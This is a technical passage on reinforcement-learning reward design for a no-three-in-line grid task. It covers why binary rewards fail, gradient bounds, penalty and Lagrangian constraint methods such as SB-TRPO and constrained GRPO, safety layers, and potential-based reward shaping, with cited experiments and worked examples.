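Compounding errors don't explain the sudden failure at 11×11 well, as the earlier calculation of risk per placement suggested. An agent that gets each placement right with probability 0.97 has a 0.97²⁰ = 0.54 chance of completing a 10×10 grid and a 0.97²² = 0.51 chance of completing an 11×11 grid. At the same accuracy, success wouldn't fall to 1% until the grid was about 76×76. The training signal wouldn't weaken either, since p(1−p) is about 0.25 at both sizes.

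If a "right" placement is one that leaves a perfect configuration reachable, then p is exactly the product of the chances of getting each placement right, given that all the earlier ones were right. The assumption that this chance is always 0.97 is weak. Late placements are harder than early ones because few legal cells remain, and accuracy at every step may be lower on the larger grid. If it is, something other than the two extra placements must have lowered it, and the compounding account doesn't identify what.

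Rare successes can better explain an abrupt failure, because each success makes further ones more likely. Suppose the graded part of the reward brings an agent to a probability p = 0.0001 of producing a perfect 10×10 grid. Over 500,000 episodes, it would produce about 50 perfect grids on average even if p never improved, and learning from the first few would lead to many more. Now suppose p is 117 times lower at 11×11, which is the ratio for an agent that knows only the row-and-column rule. The agent would then average 0.4 perfect grids over the same number of episodes, with about a two-in-three chance of producing none. The two agents would have very different final success rates despite having learned nearly the same things before their first success.

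These values of p are invented, but they show how a rare +100 reward could produce an abrupt failure. Ramanathan and colleagues didn't report the real values.

### Proofs that the gradient can vanish

Agarwal and colleagues proved that the gradient can be tiny even when it is calculated exactly rather than estimated from samples. Their example is a chain of H+2 states with four actions in each. The only reward is at the far end, and one action in each state leads towards it. The weights are the action probabilities. If the policy gives the advancing action a probability below 1/4 in every state, and no action has probability zero, the size of the gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4). Yet the policy falls short of the best one by at least about an eighth of the largest possible return. Many higher derivatives are just as small, so methods that use the curvature of the objective don't easily escape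 this region either.

The theorem's conditions cover the gradient itself only for long chains, with H of about 560 or more, so it doesn't formally apply to an episode of 22 placements. The intuition still applies, because a policy that advances a quarter of the time makes 22 correct moves in a row with probability 4⁻²², or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that exploration algorithms such as RMAX can solve the same chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length. Their result is therefore about policy gradients that start from a poor policy and use no special exploration method.

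A long path to the reward isn't necessary for the gradient to vanish. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound for any reward between −1 and 1 and any model that chooses its tokens through a softmax:

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \le 6\,L\,\kappa\;\big(\text{standard deviation of the reward}\big)^{2/3}.$$

V is the expected reward on input x, L is the length of the output, and κ measures how strongly the network's scores respond to its weights. For a 0/1 reward the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so the bound shrinks only as the cube root of p, which is weaker than the factor of p derived above. The theorem is more useful for graded rewards, because it shows that they can also give an agent little signal. If the 11×11 agent had produced the same flawed grid every time, its return would never have varied,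 and the gradient would have been zero even though the reward was dense.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues extended the result to PPO, whose gradient matches the ordinary policy gradient at the start of each round of updates. They also tested for the effect on seven text-generation datasets. In three of them, many inputs had low average rewards and little variation in reward between answers, and reinforcement learning did little to improve the rewards on those inputs. Raising the learning rate or adding an entropy bonus wasn't enough. A brief phase of supervised training on good answers worked much better, and for some datasets, using only 1% of the inputs gave 96% of the benefit. Adam didn't solve the problem either, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, in which inputs with varied rewards outweigh the rest. This problem with Adam doesn't arise on a single fixed grid, because there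 is only one input.

In later work, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance of the reward to the power −1/3. Their proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. They also proved, for a simpler model with a separate score for every possible answer, that a reward which ranks all answers correctly can be arbitrarily slower to learn from than an inaccurate one. A 0/1 reward for perfect grids has this problem at the start of training. It never gives an invalid grid a 1, but it gives nearly every grid the agent produces the same value.

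The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward, so a reward that suits one model can be too sparse to be of much use to another.

### How much depends on the starting policy

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, worked out how the cost of learning from outcome rewards depends on the base model, the language model before reinforcement learning begins. They assume that each prompt has exactly one correct answer, that only the model's last layer learns, and that a fixed margin γ separates right tokens from wrong ones. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, a variant of policy gradient can bring the error down to ε using a number of reward checks on the order of

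$$\frac{1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Going from α = 0.18 to α = 0.001 thus raises the first term from about 6 to 1,000. If the base model does no better than random guessing, 1/α becomes kᴺ, where k is the number of possible tokens and N the length of the answer. In the worst case no other algorithm that learns from outcome rewards can do substantially better. A cleverer exploration method can solve the chain, but here a wrong answer reveals almost nothing about where the right one is.

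Their experiments are consistent with this. Further training made the language model Qwen3-8B more likely to answer a set of mathematics problems correctly overall, but the base and trained versions both had an estimated success rate of zero on the hardest problems. Those estimates come from a limited number of samples, so the true rates may be slightly above zero. Some researchers argue that outcome rewards can give a model abilities its base version lacked, while others find that training mostly makes its existing answers more reliable.

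With feedback after every token, the exponential term kᴺ becomes roughly Nk. For 22 choices among 121 options, this reduces the term from about 10⁴⁶ to 2,662. But the feedback has to be very informative. In that model, it shows whether the answer so far matches the correct one. On the grid, the equivalent would be showing whether a perfect configuration is still reachable, which the +1 for a legal placement does not do.

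A good starting policy can also deteriorate during training. Huang and colleagues measure a policy's quality by coverage, the expected number of attempts needed to produce one of the best answers. They construct a problem on which the base model needs at most six attempts on average. Training it by REINFORCE with exact gradients increases that number exponentially before it falls again, even though the average reward rises throughout.

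For example, suppose a policy gives a perfect answer, worth 1, with probability 1/6 and a near miss, worth 0.9, with probability 1/2. The remaining 1/3 is spread over a huge number of answers worth 0, so the expected reward is about 0.62. Under the exact gradient, the perfect answer's score rises at a rate of 0.064 and the near miss's at 0.142, mainly because the policy produces the near miss three times as often. Softmax probabilities depend on relative scores, so the perfect answer becomes less likely even though its score rises.

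Coverage collapse can't happen on a single problem with a 0/1 reward and exact gradients, because the expected reward and the success probability are the same number. It is therefore a risk of graded rewards, including ones that are almost as high for one violation as for none. To prevent it, Huang and colleagues penalise the policy for moving far from a reference policy, and keep resetting that reference to the latest version of the policy. They proved that this avoids the exponential delay for simplified forms of PPO and GRPO, assuming that the model's features are fixed and that the reward is a linear function of them.

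So binary rewards can work well when p starts high enough. They have been particularly successful for language models in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer and the base model already solves a fair share of the problems. They also give no reward for a near miss. On the 11×11 grid, Ramanathan and colleagues ran about 2,800 episodes per training round. An agent that already succeeded 3% of the time would produce about 84 perfect grids per round, which is plenty for training with a 0/1 reward. An untrained agent would need about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ rounds to produce one, so something else has to raise p before the 0/1 reward becomes useful.

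## Penalties for violations

An agent that almost never completes a perfect grid needs another signal to learn from, and a penalty for each violation can provide one. But someone has to choose the penalty's size, and both small and large penalties can cause problems.

### How large a fixed penalty should be

The simplest method subtracts a price from the task reward r whenever the agent incurs a cost c:

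$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a)$$

On the grid, c would be 1 for a placement that completes a line and 0 for any other, and λ is the penalty. Suppose an agent earns +1 for every point it places, loses λ for every point that completes a line, and can stop at any time. Suppose also that early in training, each placement after the second has a 20% risk of completing a line. One more point then adds 1 − 0.2λ to the reward on average, while a point certain to complete a line adds 1 − λ.

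| Penalty λ | Certain violation | Placement with 20% risk | Most profitable behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.9 | Fill the grid and ignore the lines |
| 3 | −2 | +0.4 | Keep placing points but avoid lines |
| 10 | −9 | −1 | Stop after two points |

At λ = 0.5 a violation still yields a net gain, while at λ = 10 the agent does best by not acting. A skilled agent with a 1% risk would still gain 0.9 from each further point, but an agent that stops after two points gets no practice on crowded grids and never becomes skilled. Only penalties between 1 and 5 work here, and at a 50% risk only those between 1 and 2 do. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) also warn, in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, that a penalty large enough to make violations rare can produce an overly conservative policy early in training, which slows exploration.

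Ramanathan and colleagues' agent had to place all 2n points, so it couldn't learn from the −10 penalty to stop placing them early. A larger penalty could still have made it too cautious. Suppose the agent can reliably produce an 11×11 grid with one violation, and that other moves would give a perfect grid with probability p and five violations otherwise. Assuming the study's rewards are additive, and ignoring the discount, the riskier moves have the higher average return only when p exceeds 8% for a penalty of 1, 30% for a penalty of 10 and 68% for a penalty of 100. Raising the penalty, one of the untested fixes for the failure at 11×11, might therefore have made the agent more likely to keep producing a grid with one violation.

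A penalty that works on one task can fail on another, as an early experiment showed. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) used PPO to train six simulated robots whose average motor torque was supposed to stay below 25%. A penalty of 0.1 brought the four-legged Ant within the limit and reduced its reward from 1,313 to 1,012. The same penalty reduced HalfCheetah's reward from 2,990 to −0.4. The Humanoid exceeded the limit even at a penalty of 100, which also reduced its reward by four-fifths.

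Quint and colleagues penalised a simulated cheetah for jerking its joints back and forth. As they raised the penalty, violations fell from about 83 per episode to 17 but never reached zero, and the final reward was less than half of what it was without the penalty. On a simpler task with a robot arm, a moderate penalty brought the measured violations to zero with no loss of reward. So penalties can work when the rule is easy to follow, but they can't be raised without limit when it isn't, partly because extreme penalties increase the variance of the reward and can destabilise a neural network's training (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020, *Deep Constrained Q-learning*).

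### Setting a limit instead of a price

A designer often knows how many violations are acceptable but not what each one should cost. A constrained Markov decision process takes the acceptable number as its starting point. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward $J_R$ among those whose expected cost $J_C$ stays within a limit d:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

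The standard approach keeps the penalty but adjusts it during training. It combines the reward and the constraint in one expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

The penalty λ is now a Lagrange multiplier. Training alternates between two updates. A policy-gradient step raises L by using r − λc as the reward, and a slower step with size η changes the multiplier:

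$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

With a limit of 0.1 violations per episode and η = 0.5, λ rises by 0.3 if a batch of episodes averages 0.7 violations. If a later batch averages 0.04, λ falls by 0.03, and the penalty counts for less relative to the task reward.

Tessler and colleagues tested a version of this method on their six robots. HalfCheetah earned a reward of 1,547, compared with none under the fixed penalty of 0.1. But its torque was 26.7%, and it was one of three robots that ended above the 25% limit. All three exceeded it by less than two percentage points, which hardly matters for motor wear but would count as failure under a hard constraint. On Walker2d, the adaptive method earned less reward and used more torque than a fixed penalty of 0.1.

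Their proof that the method converges to a policy within the limit assumes that every local minimum of the expected cost is within the limit, so a policy that breaks the limit can always reduce its cost through small changes. No-three-in-line may well violate this assumption. If the 11×11 agent was stuck on its near miss, there was no lower-cost policy nearby for a rising multiplier to push it towards.

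### Average limits and the special case of zero

A limit on the average number of violations per episode is weaker than a hard constraint, but a small limit still keeps most episodes free of violations. The expected number of violations is at least as large as the probability of having one or more, so a policy that meets a limit of d = 0.01 has no violations in at least 99% of episodes.

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning uses far looser limits. In Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, the limit is commonly 25. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, compared limits of 0 and 15 on four of these tasks. One method they tested, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), makes small policy updates and focuses only on reducing cost when no small update would meet the limit. On a swimming task with a speed limit, raising the allowed cost from 0 to 15 cut CPO's share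 of episodes without violations from 99% to 0.1%.

They conclude that on easier tasks the looser limit made the agents less safe without much improving their rewards, but their figures are more mixed. On a task where a car drives in circles within a boundary, CPO's share of clean episodes fell from 99% to 54%, but its average reward rose from about 1 to 8.3, even with every unclean episode counted as 0. At a limit of 0, CPO had been safe mainly because it barely circled.

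At d = 0, the limit that matches a hard constraint, the multiplier behaves differently. The update becomes

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\, J_C(\pi),$$

and because $J_C$ can't be negative, λ can't fall. Every batch that contains a violation raises it, and a clean batch merely leaves it where it was. If the violation rate after k updates falls like 1/k, the increases add up without bound. If it falls like 1/k², they level off.

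The larger problem is that frequent violations at the start of training can push the multiplier λ so high that the agent learns to avoid acting, and later good behaviour can't bring λ down again. Wagner and colleagues add that the results depend heavily on λ's initial value, since a small one can permit unsafe behaviour and a large one can cause lasting caution.

### SB-TRPO

Wagner and colleagues designed Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation (SB-TRPO) for a limit of exactly zero. It builds on TRPO and keeps that method's cap on the size of each policy update. Within that cap, SB-TRPO computes the step $\Delta_r$ that raises reward the most and the step $\Delta_c$ that lowers cost the most. It then mixes them,

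$$\Delta = (1-\mu)\,\Delta_r + \mu\,\Delta_c,$$

and uses the smallest μ that still achieves a fixed fraction β of the largest possible cost reduction. They set β to 0.75. Suppose the reward step would add 1 violation per episode and the cost step would remove 4. The update must remove 3, which gives μ = 0.8.

Setting β to 1 prioritises lowering cost whenever the policy is unsafe, as CPO does. This can fail, for example, when an agent earns a reward for entering a room where one of two actions risks a cost. The best policy enters and takes the safe action. But as long as the unsafe action keeps some probability, entering carries some risk, and the quickest way to lower the cost includes entering less often. Wagner and colleagues prove that CPO's updates can never raise the probability of entering above its initial value. With β below 1, part of each update can still go towards increasing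 reward. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that the idealised version of SB-TRPO approaches zero cost and the highest reward available at zero cost.

The experiments covered seven Safety Gymnasium tasks and ten existing methods, all with a cost limit of 0. Each training run lasted 20 million steps, with five random seeds. The table gives the share of clean episodes, followed by the average reward with unclean episodes counted as 0. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with an adaptive multiplier.

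| Task | SB-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%, 7.5 | 86%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 |
| Point Push | 79%, 0.33 | 59%, −0.29 | 77%, −1.2 |
| Car Push | 71%, 0.38 | 65%, −0.13 | 93%, −1.3 |
| Point Goal | 68%, 1.6 | 47%, 1.3 | 86%, −1.3 |
| Car Goal | 66%, 1.4 | 45%, 1.2 | 82%, −0.73 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%, 860 | 58%, 510 | 100%, 880 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98%, 48 | 57%, 18 | 99%, −3.8 |

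SB-TRPO matched or beat PPO-Lagrangian on both measures in every task. CPO was safer on three of the harder tasks, but its rewards were negative. PPO-Lagrangian's 58% on Hopper Velocity had a standard deviation of 44 percentage points across seeds, which suggests that some runs were almost entirely safe and others almost entirely unsafe. This fits the claim that a multiplier with a zero limit is sensitive to how training begins.

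Yet SB-TRPO still broke the rule in about a third of episodes on the two Goal tasks, and no method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. Wagner and colleagues attribute this partly to noisy gradients and to a sparse cost signal, since a robot that narrowly misses a hazard incurs no cost. They recommend adding safeguards when the agent is deployed.

### Constrained GRPO

GRPO adds a complication because it rescales rewards within each group of samples. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that this rescaling can distort the multipliers. The obvious approach combines the reward and costs into one number and then normalises it. After normalisation, a component with multiplier $\lambda_k$ has an effective weight of

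$$\tilde\lambda_k = \lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of that component within the group and $\sigma_S$ that of the combined number.

Suppose reaching a goal has weight 0.9 and stepping on lava has weight 0.1. If one episode in eight reaches the goal, the goal reward has a standard deviation of 0.33. If the number of lava steps has a standard deviation of 5, lava contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to the combined signal, while the goal contributes only 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.3. The lava penalty outweighs the goal reward despite having a ninth of its nominal weight. Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise each component separately and then combine the resulting advantages, so the effective weights remain 0.9 and 0.1.

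One experiment compared two approaches, combining the rewards and combining the advantages, on a 10×10 grid with lava on a fifth of its cells. The agent had to reach a random goal, for a single reward of 1, without stepping on lava or letting its battery fall below 10%. The violation rate for each constraint was limited to 0.01, and training lasted 512,000 episodes with each of five seeds. Combining the rewards drove both violation rates close to zero early on, even though the multipliers stayed small, and results varied more between seeds. Learning was more stable when the advantages were combined, and the violation rates rose towards their limits.

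A second test used fixed penalties. With combined rewards, even the smallest lava weight, 0.01, brought lava visits close to their minimum. With combined advantages, lava visits fell gradually as the weight increased, and the agent reached the goal more often.

Girgis and colleagues treat near-zero violations in their gridworld as a fault because the agent leaves its violation budget unused. A hard constraint has no such budget, so fewer violations would be an improvement. The experiment therefore shows that combining advantages gives better control over a trade-off, but it doesn't test whether the method can eliminate violations.

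Their driving experiment is more relevant to all-or-nothing rewards. They trained a vision-language model to plan a car's path and scored each scene from 0 to 1, with a collision or another serious error setting the score to 0. Before reinforcement learning, the model averaged 0.651 on real scenes. Training it with GRPO on that score lowered the average to 0.612 and raised the share of scenes with an at-fault collision from 4.7% to 10.3%. When they treated the serious errors as separate constraints, each with a limit of 1%, the average rose to 0.774 with combined advantages and 0.743 with combined rewards. PPO with multipliers reached 0.737, so most of the gain came from separating the constraints rather than from how GRPO combined them. The best version still left the drivable area in 7% of scenes, far above the 1% limit.

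### Why a few violations remain

Penalties can lower the score of an illegal move but can't make it minus infinity. A softmax policy that samples its moves and is trained with penalties alone therefore always has some chance of violating a constraint.

How quickly the risk falls is clearest with one legal and one illegal move. Let q be the probability of the illegal move and D the difference in return between the two. With exact gradients and small q,

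$$\frac{dq}{dt} \approx -2Dq^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{q} \approx \frac{1}{q_0} + 2Dt,$$

where t is the number of updates times the learning rate. If a legal move earns +1 and an illegal one −10, then D = 11. Reducing the risk from 1% to 0.1% takes t = 41, and going from there to 0.01% takes another 409. Each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as long as the one before. A penalty of 100 would make every stage about nine times shorter, but q would still never reach zero.

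Methods like CPO have a similar limit even without a softmax. They cap the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far an update moves the policy. Wagner and colleagues note in their analysis of CPO that this divergence becomes infinite if an update gives zero probability to an action that the old policy might have taken. The unsafe action therefore keeps some probability after any finite number of updates.

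A policy whose probabilities never reach zero can't guarantee that it will avoid violations, but it can make them very rare. If each of the 20 risky placements on an 11×11 grid had a one-in-a-million chance of a violation, 99.998% of episodes would have none. The violation rates of a third in Wagner and colleagues' harder tasks are far too high for nonzero probabilities alone to explain.

The argument also fails if the deployed agent always takes its most probable action. Suppose a legal move has a probability of 90% at each of the 20 risky placements. An agent that samples its moves finishes only 12% of its grids without a violation, but one that always takes the most probable move finishes all of them, because that move is always legal. Penalties don't guarantee that the most probable move is legal in every position the agent reaches, either. An agent that always takes that move produces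 the same grid every time, so if the move is illegal in even one position, every episode fails.

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) confirms that removing the randomness isn't enough. Dalal and colleagues trained agents with DDPG, a policy-gradient method whose network outputs a single action instead of probabilities. In four tasks, the agents had to steer a ball or a spaceship to a target without crossing a boundary. They were penalised for coming too close to the boundary, and the researchers tried six widths for the penalised zone, with ten seeds each. After every training episode, the researchers ran an evaluation episode and recorded whether it ended in a violation.

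Every width left a significant share of episodes with violations, and no width was best across tasks. In the spaceship tasks, the penalties made matters worse and led to very negative returns. The violation totals include evaluations from early in training, so they don't show how often the final policies failed. Dalal and colleagues kept the size of the penalty fixed in each task, so a different size might have worked better.

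They then removed the penalty and added a safety layer, a calculation that corrects each action before the agent carries it out. They trained a small network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task to predict how an action would change the distance to each boundary. If the predicted result breaks a limit, the layer changes the action just enough to satisfy that limit. For example, if a ball at position 0.85 must not go past 0.90 and the policy would move it by 0.08, the layer shortens the move to 0.05.

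With the safety layer, the agents committed no violations in any of the ten runs on any of the four tasks. They also learned faster, and in the spaceship tasks only they learned to reach the target. The method suits these tasks because a correction in the last few steps can still prevent a crash. On the grid, an equivalent layer would block every cell that completes a line, but an agent in a dead end would eventually have no cells left to choose.

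## Potential-based reward shaping

A badly chosen penalty can make the wrong behaviour optimal, as when an agent stops placing points for fear of a violation. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of extra reward never has this effect. The designer first picks a potential Φ(s), a number that scores how promising each state looks. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its usual reward plus

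$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent receives a bonus when the potential Φ rises and a penalty when it falls. According to the theorem, adding these rewards leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, even if Φ is a poor guide to the task.

### Agents that circle

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) shows what can go wrong with other bonuses. A bicycle has to travel along a row of positions to a goal with a reward of 100, and each step has a reward of −1. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each trip forward and back gains 1. Without discounting, the bicycle collects more reward by riding back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

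Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the starting point.

Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for successive positions remove the net gain from stepping forward and back. A step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4, so the round trip totals −2, as it did before shaping.

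*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also states the converse of the theorem: apart from a rescaling of the original reward, a reward that depends on transitions preserves the optimal policies in every environment only if it has the potential form. Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to check. One alternative is PIES, a method described in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), which shrinks the extra rewards to zero during training.

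### The proof, and the potential of the last state

The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode that visits states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. If the last potential is zero, the shaping terms add up to −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence because the starting state comes before its first move. Shaping therefore changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

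A nonzero potential at the end of an episode can make the agent learn to prefer the wrong outcome. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 0.99, the final step gives 990 for the first ending and 109.9 for the second, so the agent learns to prefer the first. Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit.

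The point puzzle has the same problem if Φ is the number of legal cells left, meaning empty cells that would complete no line. A perfect grid has none, because every row already holds two points. But this 3×3 grid has two lines and still has a legal cell, at the top centre:

```
. . X
X . X
X X X
```

Suppose a perfect grid earns 1, any other grid earns 0, and future rewards are not discounted. If the final state's potential counts, the flawed grid gets 1 from the leftover cell and ties with a perfect grid.

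Requiring the potential to be zero at the end also limits what this kind of shaping can do. A designer could set Φ to −10 times the number of triples in a line, so that each violation lowers the reward by 10 as soon as it happens. But when the potential returns to zero on the last step, the agent regains all the reward it lost this way. A lasting penalty for flawed grids therefore cannot be potential-based.

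### A worked example on the 3×3 grid

In this example, the potential Φ is the number of legal cells, γ = 1, and the final potential is zero. The empty grid has Φ = 9. A point in the centre leaves 8 legal cells. A second point in the corner (0,0) fills that cell and rules out the opposite corner, which leaves 6. The table continues this episode and compares it with one that ends in a perfect grid.

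| Placement | Centre opening | Φ after | Shaping reward | Perfect grid | Φ after | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) | 8 | −1 | (0,1) | 8 | −1 |
| 2 | (0,0) | 6 | −2 | (0,2) | 6 | −2 |
| 3 | (0,1) | 3 | −3 | (1,0) | 5 | −1 |
| 4 | (1,2) | 1 | −2 | (1,2) | 2 | −3 |
| 5 | (2,0) | 0 | −1 | (2,0) | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | any empty cell | 0 | 0 | (2,1) | 0 | −1 |
| Total | | | −9 | | | −9 |

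The shaping rewards total −9 in both episodes, though they arrive at different times. With an all-or-nothing reward of 1, the return is −8 for the perfect grid and −9 for the flawed one, so the gap is still 1. At γ = 0.99 the individual shaping rewards change slightly (the first becomes −1.08), but their discounted sum is still exactly −9.

### Why the policy gradient doesn't change

The same sum works from any step of the episode. If the last potential is zero, the shaped return from step t onwards is

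$$\tilde G_t = G_t - \Phi(s_t).$$

The subtracted term depends only on the state in which the agent chose its action, so it is a baseline and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The reward for a single move also depends on the state the move leads to, through Φ(s_{t+1}), but the next reward subtracts that potential.

For an agent that learns from complete returns, as in REINFORCE, potential-based shaping therefore can't create a learning signal when every episode scores zero, and it may add noise. In the 3×3 example, an unshaped agent that fails has a return of 0 and makes no update. The shaped agent has a return of −9 from the first move, so it makes that move less likely. These updates cancel on average, but each batch still pushes the policy in a random direction. Once the agent starts to succeed, a well-chosen potential can reduce noise, as any good baseline can.

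In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) used this property to train a language model on token-by-token rewards taken from another model's log-probabilities. These rewards equal the underlying reward plus a potential-based term that would have been hard to estimate. With REINFORCE, they didn't need to estimate it, because the term acts as a baseline.

In GRPO, the shaping terms cancel exactly when each episode gets a single score. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) defines that score as the discounted sum of the episode's rewards. All answers in a group start from the same prompt, so shaping with the same discount lowers every score by Φ(s₀). The group mean falls by the same amount and the standard deviation stays the same, so the advantages don't change. With Φ(s₀) = 9, eight failed 3×3 grids would each score −9 instead of 0 and still produce no update.

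### How a critic lets shaping guide early updates

PPO usually works differently, because its advantages depend partly on a critic's predictions. The weighted sum of critic errors that Ramanathan and colleagues used is called Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, introduced:

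$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

At λ = 1 this is the full return minus the critic's prediction. A smaller λ relies more on the critic, which reduces noise but biases the gradient if the critic is wrong.

With shaping, the critic's error δ becomes

$$\tilde\delta_t = r_t+\gamma\big[V(s_{t+1})+\Phi(s_{t+1})\big]-\big[V(s_t)+\Phi(s_t)\big].$$

This is the error of an unshaped agent whose critic predicts V + Φ. A new critic typically predicts values near zero, so the shaped agent begins training with Φ as its estimate of each state's value.

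Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, had proved a similar result for Q-learning, which stores an estimated return, or Q-value, for each action in each state. He compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but has Φ(s) added to its initial Q-values. Given the same experience, both change their Q-values by the same amounts. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if those probabilities depend only on differences between Q-values in the same state. He warned that a poor potential can therefore do as much harm as poor initial values. If the initial values are too low, the time to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

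To see how much guidance PPO gets, suppose the critic predicts zero everywhere and every episode so far has earned nothing. The shaped advantage is then

$$\hat A_t = -\Phi(s_t)+\gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\Phi(s_{t+l+1}).$$

The first term is a baseline. The second favours moves that lead to states with high potential, and it vanishes at λ = 1. The weights in Ramanathan and colleagues' study correspond to λ = 0.95. With that value and no task reward, the opening move of the perfect 3×3 episode gets an advantage of −7.98 and the centre opening gets −8.15. The difference is small, but it favours the better episode before the agent has earned any reward. At λ = 1 both openings would get −9.

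This guidance fades as the critic improves. While the task reward is zero everywhere, an accurate critic predicts −Φ(s), so V + Φ and all the errors are zero. Shaping helps only if the policy reaches its first successes before then. It probably wouldn't help an agent that keeps producing the same flawed 11×11 grid, because the critic would soon learn the few states on that path.

GAE can itself be seen as reward shaping. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues point out that if the potential is the critic's prediction, the shaped reward is the TD error δ, and GAE is the sum of these rewards discounted more steeply, by γλ. A PPO agent therefore already has a learned potential, and a hand-designed one mainly helps while the learned one is still inaccurate.

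### What experiments show

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, ran the most direct test with PPO, using the same γ and λ as the no-three-in-line study. Their agent had to cross a 9×9 grid to reach a goal and could see only a small area around itself. In one task, a line of lava with a single opening blocked the way, and entering the lava ended the episode with no reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal with one based on the shortest safe path. They also tested a bonus that rewarded any reduction in straight-line distance but had no matching penalty for moving away.

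Each condition had ten runs of three million steps. The table gives the average success rate over training and, in brackets, the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

| Extra reward | 7×7 view | 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 (23%) | 0.44 (19%) |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 (53%) | 0.45 (58%) |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 (29%) | 0.79 (43%) |
| One-sided bonus | 0.00 (8%) | – |

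The shortest-path potential helped because it led the agent to the opening. Without shaping, the agent never crossed the lava line in 88% of the larger-view episodes that ran out of time. The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit. With the one-sided bonus, all ten runs failed, as did ten more on a similar task with a wall instead of lava. Those agents went round in loops, as the cyclist did.

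The extra deaths occur because the potential is zero at the end of an episode. Both distance potentials are negative before then, so any step that ends the episode, including one into lava, raises the potential to zero and earns a reward. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives a reward of about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over a whole episode, both outcomes receive the same total shaping reward, so dying is never optimal. But an agent with an untrained critic responds to the immediate reward before it learns this.

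Even the shortest-path potential could make training less reliable. On the wall task with the smaller view, three of ten runs with this shaping never learned, while every run without shaping learned. In the failed runs, going in loops until time ran out earned more undiscounted reward than reaching the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small positive reward that a negative potential adds at every step when γ is below 1. They made the potential positive by adding a constant, but two of ten runs still failed, so the cause remains unknown.

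Müller and Kudenko (2025) study the effect of such constants in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. They gave a Q-learning agent on a 25×25 grid the best possible potential, the optimal expected return from each state. The agent learned quickly when its Q-values started at 0 but failed to converge within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. In another grid experiment, adding the right constant to the potential made up for a bad starting value. When every step gave a reward of −1, however, the required constant was large, and in some runs the agent learned to wait for the time limit. The constant matters in these experiments because Q-learning builds each estimate on earlier ones. For an agent that learns from full returns, it is only a constant baseline.

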